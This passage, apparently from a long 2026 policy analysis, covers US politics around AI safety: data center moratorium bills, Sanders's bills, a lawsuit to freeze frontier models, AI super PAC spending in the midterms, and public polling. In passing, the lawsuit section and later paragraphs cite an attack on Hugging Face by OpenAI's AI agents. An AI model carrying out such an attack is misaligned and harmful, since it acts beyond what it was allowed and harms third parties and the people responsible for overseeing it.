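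*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed almost 400 state data center bills from the previous 12 months and found that worries about AI itself motivate some of the activists but are "almost entirely absent" from the bills. Thomas Cormen, a retired computer science professor who wrote the other New Hampshire draft, is a partial exception. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch* reports that he worries about AI "getting out of control", but the safeguards he wants during the pause concern power costs and clean energy.

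A state is likely to lift a moratorium once it has dealt with the problems that prompted it. A company that builds its own clean power plant and recycles its cooling water would satisfy many of these legislators, whatever AI models it trains in the data center.

### The two Sanders bills

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that directly links data centers to AI risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the United States. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or server racks that use very large amounts of power.

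The halt would end only after Congress passed a set of laws and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. They would also have to prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and require them to have local consent and provide union jobs. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which today would probably mean every country.

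The bill's findings consist mostly of warnings from AI executives and researchers. They quote the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Amodei's remark that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. So safety advocacy clearly gave these politicians arguments, but they still lack a majority. The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

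Sanders's other bill would restrict AI development rather than data centers. He and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules for reviewing models. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

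The bill's definition of superintelligence is so broad that a permanent ban could cover models already on sale. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, not only AI that far exceeds them. The day the bill was announced, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). The summary also doesn't specify how advanced a project must be for the pause to apply.

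### From a blocked permit to a slower model

If New York refuses a permit for a data center that a frontier developer planned to rent, the builder can look for a site in Pennsylvania. Digital Realty, which operates data centers, told Reuters that New York's order would probably push investment out of the state. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports moratoriums, cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute sees such moves as a reason for a federal halt, while critics conclude that moratoriums aren't worth pursuing.

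If every state stopped issuing permits, companies would have to build abroad. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points to Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 while construction continued elsewhere in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. But other countries might not be able to absorb American demand quickly. Asterisk cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts over five years. The projects waiting to connect to the grid in New York alone would need several times that increase, although many of them may never be built.

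Companies could also get more out of the data centers they already have. AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025, according to Asterisk, so owners could give AI some of the space that other work now uses. They could also replace old chips with faster ones, unless the law banned upgrades, as the Sanders bill would. Researchers would keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips.

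A rough calculation shows how these steps reduce the delay. All the figures are assumptions:

- American frontier developers plan to add computing capacity at a steady pace, with 80% of it in the United States and 4% in the one state that imposes a halt.
- The halt prevents a full year's worth of new capacity there, and builders don't catch up afterward.
- If only one state halts construction, 75% of the blocked capacity opens on time somewhere else. If all states do, 25% opens abroad.
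- Companies make up half of what is still missing by upgrading and reassigning existing data centers.
- Half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods, which keep improving at the same rate.

| Delay in months | One state | All states |
|---|---|---|
| If nothing makes up for the blocked capacity | 0.48 | 9.6 |
| After some projects move | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| After companies use existing data centers better | 0.06 | 3.6 |
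| After allowing for better methods | 0.03 | 1.8 |

A one-year halt in one state would delay frontier AI by less than a day, and a halt in all states would delay it by about eight weeks. If no projects moved and existing data centers couldn't make up any of the loss, the delay would be about a week for one state and about five months for all states. Under the original assumptions, a halt in a state that was due to host 20% of the new capacity would still cause a delay of less than five days.

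The delay would also come late, because a large data center can take about two years to open after it gets its permits. A halt that began now would mostly affect models trained around 2029. If builders then worked faster to catch up, they would undo some of the delay, and computing power might jump, as critics of a pause fear.

Rules that apply directly to development avoid most of these losses. Amodei has suggested that companies might have to wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. That could delay the successor by up to three months, compared with the nationwide halt's eight weeks, without stopping any construction.

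### What supporters hope to gain

The sponsors of the data center bill want to slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). An eight-week delay, as in the example, would give Congress little time. But the halt the sponsors propose would last until Congress passed the laws they want, which could take years, so the delay could be much longer.

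A halt could also give the public more bargaining power. Companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, but under the Sanders bill they could not, so they would have a strong reason to help pass a safety law. The same reasoning applies to state moratoriums, but the states are bargaining for other things. Haaland, for example, wants developers to build renewable energy, protect the water supply and hire union workers. A state could also demand an outside safety audit of any frontier developer that rents space in a new data center, but none of the plans in the table appears to do this.

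Some supporters already suspect the bargaining will go badly. New Mexico is home to Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will serve OpenAI and Oracle. State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena thinks some legislators who helped bring the project to the state now back a moratorium to weaken the rules that follow.

The best argument for these moratoriums may be that ordinary people can get them passed. A resident of a small town has almost no influence over a training run, but can persuade the town council to reject a data center. More than 100 American communities had enacted moratoriums by March 2026, while Congress still has not passed a frontier AI law after three years of advocacy. One reader who replied to Asterisk's criticism defended the Sanders bill as coalition building, arguing that people worried about jobs or the environment might listen to warnings about AI if the warnings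 come from someone who takes their concerns seriously.

### Why many safety advocates are unconvinced

Safety advocates are divided over the data center bill. Some of its opponents want something much stricter, such as an international treaty against superintelligence. They object that the bill would delay AI development by a few months at most and would associate AI safety with complaints about water use that they consider exaggerated. Some of these opponents would still be pleased if the bill made a pause respectable to discuss and then failed to pass.

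Nat Purser, who wrote the Asterisk piece and shares many of Sanders's worries about AI, thinks data centers are the wrong target. Those with powerful racks also serve ordinary business computing, so the bill would cover facilities that have little to do with frontier AI. She calls its conditions "a progressive policy grab bag" and objects to using America's temporary lead in chips to press labor and environmental rules on other countries. She would rather have Congress fund a federal institute with the authority to test frontier models, tighten controls on chip exports and protect whistleblowers.

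Her objection to the conditions is persuasive. A legislator who supports safety reviews might oppose union requirements, and under the bill a dispute over either could keep the halt in place. Countries that already review AI carefully could lose access to American hardware because they have no law sharing AI companies' wealth. China would keep building data centers and making its own chips. A delay of eight weeks would probably not let Chinese developers catch up, but a halt with no end date might.

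Purser also worries that a bill led by progressives could turn AI safety into a "left" issue when it needs support from both parties, though she concedes that it might instead push Republicans to think harder about AI. Bipartisan support seems possible, since Republicans in New Hampshire support a moratorium, and Axios notes that Sanders and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon both oppose data centers. But Republicans who object to higher electricity bills haven't agreed to federal review of AI models, and they may lose interest in AI once that problem is solved.

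Critics from other parts of the political spectrum agree that a moratorium is a poor substitute for governing AI. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Turner Lee and West, calls for holding the companies accountable. The libertarian Cato Institute describes moratoriums as a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that could leave the disputes over resources unresolved.

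The socialist magazine Jacobin also wants democratic oversight of AI, but considers a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder for the Left". Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues that halting construction would probably worsen the concentration of wealth. A halt could do this by making existing data centers scarcer and more valuable. Companies that already owned them could charge higher rents, and a new developer might find no space at any price. That would protect the leading companies from competition more than a disclosure law like SB 53 does.

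### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits are instead asking a court to freeze new AI models. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, in San Francisco Superior Court (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

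No statute forbids the companies from building more capable models, so the nonprofits rely on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which bans unfair business practices in general terms. They allege in their complaint that the companies are violating three state policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorized access. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the nonprofits cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They also cite a California law that stops developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

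The plaintiffs want the court to bar the five companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best current one. The Tom's Guide article *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that people could still use today's chatbots.

Much of the complaint quotes the defendants. It cites Musk's statement that AI could destroy civilization and a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. As in the Fable dispute, speaking openly about risk has caused problems for Anthropic. Other companies could respond by saying less about risk, though advocates who want a halt may still think the complaint is worthwhile.

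The suit faces several obstacles. One is that private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement.

The plaintiffs will have more trouble convincing a judge that a court should decide this. In an earlier case, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show they were safe. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The California defendants will probably make a similar argument. They can add that the state's legislature has already decided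 how to promote safe frontier AI, choosing disclosure over a ban in SB 53. The plaintiffs could answer that a law requiring companies to publish safety plans doesn't permit them to endanger the public.

An order would also be difficult to write. A new model may be better than the old one at programming but worse at chemistry, and the court would have to decide whether that made it more capable. The ban might stop a company from releasing a safer model because it was also better at mathematics. The ban would bind only the five defendants, so developers elsewhere could continue and perhaps hire the defendants' staff.

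State officials have asked for less. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October, eight states sued to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida's request is still pending. A judge might find a condition like Florida's easier to justify than a complete halt, because OpenAI could meet it and continue its work. After Florida filed its request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But the company was already under pressure because of the Hugging Face attack, so it's hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed to the pause.

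## Has the advocacy provoked a political backlash?

Some opponents of AI regulation were clearly reacting to safety advocates. The White House draft that leaked in November 2025 blamed state AI laws on people spreading fear, and a political fund backed by AI investors made a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law its first major target.

Critics who speak of a backlash usually argue that the campaigns for state bills and the warnings about extinction united the industry against regulation and made AI safety look like a Democratic cause, and so led to the push for preemption. The advocacy backfired in this way only if safety rules are now harder to pass than they would have been if the advocates had kept quiet or used different tactics.

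### Did advocates neglect Republicans?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, thinks the advocates' tactics were bad. He says other advocates ignored his advice between 2022 and 2024 to insist on co-sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorsed. He especially criticizes the push for President Biden's executive order, since an order can't have Republican co-sponsors. The order couldn't stop a risky release, so advocates still needed Congress, and Green-Lowe thinks bypassing Congress made further laws harder to pass.

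The order's defenders reply that Congress was unlikely to pass anything soon, and that the order made companies and officials take safety testing more seriously. The damage may also have been limited. Green-Lowe found in 2025 that Republican congressional staff weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were mostly waiting to learn Trump's position. He attributed the party's opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done.

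A Republican sponsor would probably have helped a state AI bill in 2023, but having one hasn't been enough since. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored a frontier AI bill in Utah, and it still died after the White House objected.

### The argument over a mass movement

Anton Leicht opposes public organizing partly because he worries about "crackpot protesters". He also argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement needs a fixed demand, while good AI policy has to change with the technology. A movement organized around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be stuck with a demand that no longer makes sense. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling. Reductions in extinction risk aren't visible in this way, so Leicht expects an AI safety movement to drift toward causes that are easier to understand, such as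 hostility to large companies.

Leicht also thinks organizing could undermine existing public support. In his view, the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed because senators believed the public's opposition was spontaneous. If safety funders had been recruiting people to call senators, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the calls. The later plan to send California legislators 23,552 calls is open to this objection. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, like the youth organization Encode, which has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

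Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents the opposite case. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will pass AI laws regardless, and that the organized groups that take part will shape them. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants advocates to approach people worried about their children or a nearby data center. He says advocates who refuse to take these "side roads" are stuck.

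Leicht replies that extinction risk would then drop out of whatever law passed. The state data center bills support his view, since they contain almost nothing about AI risk. But safety advocates didn't create the anger over data centers, and it would exist whether or not they joined in. Their own protests are still tiny. The one outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

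Felix de Simone of PauseAI US wants a broad movement too, but told Transformer that it must not become partisan the way climate change did in the United States as the climate movement grew.

### The super PACs

Leading the Future, launched in 2025, is an industry-backed network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

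The super PAC network's advertisements mostly avoided AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that they would discuss subjects such as jobs and immigration instead. That suggests the network's strategists didn't expect voters to share their anger at safety advocates.

The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). Amodei also gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave money to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that it not go toward elections.

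Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. An independent tracker that Stan cites puts total AI super PAC spending lower, at $79 million, but covers only House and Senate races.

The table shows some of the main contests, with figures from Stan; NDTV Profit; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026); and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

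| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, US Senate | Leading the Future and a linked super PAC: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana, US House | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint lost |
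| North Carolina, Democratic primary for US House | Public First: more than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California, US House | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| Florida governor | Leading the Future: more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, a Republican | Donalds won, but came out for state AI rules |

Leading the Future has a better overall record than Public First. At least 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). But many of its candidates were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the crypto industry also raised its win rate by backing candidates who were likely to win. The industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

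### Bores and Fiefia

On June 23, 2026, two state legislators who had written frontier AI bills faced primary voters.

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a prominent supporter of regulation, and the defeat might frighten other legislators. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation. The attacks on Bores may even have helped him at first. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reported the day before the vote that he had gained support since they began. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) noted that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

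The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October he wouldn't give again. By late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. The money for Graham came in the last weeks.

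In Utah, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, four months after the White House opposed Fiefia's frontier AI bill. Fiefia won by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but sponsoring the bill clearly didn't ruin his standing with Republicans.

### What the public wants

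Polls show broad support for AI rules in both parties. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty percent said yes (88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans). The Los Angeles Times cites a Pew Research Center finding that 58% of adults were concerned the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

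Pew has also asked whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 52% in August 2023, a few months after the first open letters, and 50% in June 2025. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026) reports that the 2025 share was about half in each party. If safety campaigns had made Republican voters less concerned about AI, a gap between the parties should have appeared by then.

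Voters were more pessimistic in NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 election, where two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. NBC asked a different question from Pew and polled only people who voted, so the two results don't measure a trend. More than half of voters also told NBC that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues.

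That doesn't mean the election was a vote for frontier AI laws. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in the network's exit poll of thousands of voters, data centers were a major factor for over half of them but not the most important issue. Another CBS News report on the same poll (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and found that voters who thought the economy was bad favored Democrats. The Straits Times' *US midterms* also cites the war in Iran and the usual losses of a president's party as factors.

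### Fear of catastrophe and fear of the electricity bill

People who dislike AI often have little in common with people who fear losing control of it. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults in which 65% opposed data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, people mentioned the environment in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% of answers expressed distrust of AI or its makers, which could include fear of a catastrophe but also many other concerns.

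Poll answers depend heavily on whether the pollster mentions the danger first. EIN Presswire's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), a press release that collects polls, cites a December 2025 YouGov survey in which 77% were concerned that AI could pose a risk to humanity. It also cites a Pew study in which 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. But in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll that compared people's worries about AI, extinction came last in every demographic group, according to Transformer.

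Protecting children is a separate concern, and an easier one for Republicans to act on, as the companion chatbot laws in Republican states show. Most people will agree when asked that AI might threaten humanity, but they are more likely to vote or go to a meeting about issues that affect them more directly. Politicians can therefore satisfy many of them without passing any of the laws that safety advocates want most.

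### Would the push for preemption have come anyway?

The order of events partly supports the backlash theory. California's fight over SB 1047 came in 2024, the moratorium on state AI laws was proposed in May 2025, and Leading the Future was launched that August. Leading the Future's attack on Bores was a direct response to a safety law.

But technology companies were asking Congress to override state laws on other subjects well before the AI safety campaigns. California passed a consumer privacy law in 2018. The next year, 51 chief executives, including Amazon's Jeff Bezos, signed a letter from the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, asking for a national privacy law to replace the states' separate ones.

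The crypto industry is an even closer comparison. Sledge describes Leading the Future as modeled on Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake spent $166 million in the 2026 cycle, about three times as much as Leading the Future. An industry with a lot of money and an unwelcome regulator will evidently spend heavily on elections even without any warnings of catastrophe. AI companies also had many state laws to object to besides those on safety, such as Colorado's on discrimination.

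The safety campaigns probably had more effect on whom the industry attacked and what it said than on whether it fought regulation. Without them, Leading the Future might have picked a different first target, and the White House would have had no frontier AI bill to stop in Utah.

Republican states have also kept passing AI laws, and in the first half of 2026 they did so at nearly the same rate as Democratic states. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the draft Great American AI Act. Republicans would not be acting this way if their party had come to see AI regulation as a Democratic project. The resistance to frontier AI bills in Republican states came largely from the White House.

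The industry was also divided. Anthropic paid for much of the opposition to Leading the Future, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist said to be a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

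On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days police also arrested two people for shooting at the house. Those two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

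Some advocates had already tried to discourage violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two groups as clearly separate. Leicht doubts that radicals would help in this case, because AI safety groups share funders and few outsiders can tell them apart. The attacks could have done lasting damage, but candidates who supported AI safety laws did well seven months later.

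### After the elections

Two authors of state AI laws won House seats in the election: Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original law. Their wins make Bores's defeat look less like a warning to other legislators.

House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, and more than two dozen members had joined by the end of the month, Lau and colleagues report. Members plan to write AI bills and to investigate serious AI failures quickly, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. The caucus can't pass laws by itself, but Republicans would be unlikely to join a group with "AI Safety" in its name if the phrase had become a political liability in their party.

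Some of the industry has changed its position too, including Brockman, who now wants shared limits on AI's capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face and public opinion probably contributed more to this change than the advocates did. Still, if the safety campaigns did unite the industry against regulation, it stayed united for little more than a year.

AI may now be turning partisan for a different reason. Many Democrats campaigned against technology companies in 2026, and Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Advocates could end up with the party label they feared, because of the industry's donations and the Democrats' response.

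That would matter most in the Senate, where Democrats will still need a few Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so Public First has fewer Republican allies. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028, and it needs far fewer senators to block a bill than advocates need to pass one.
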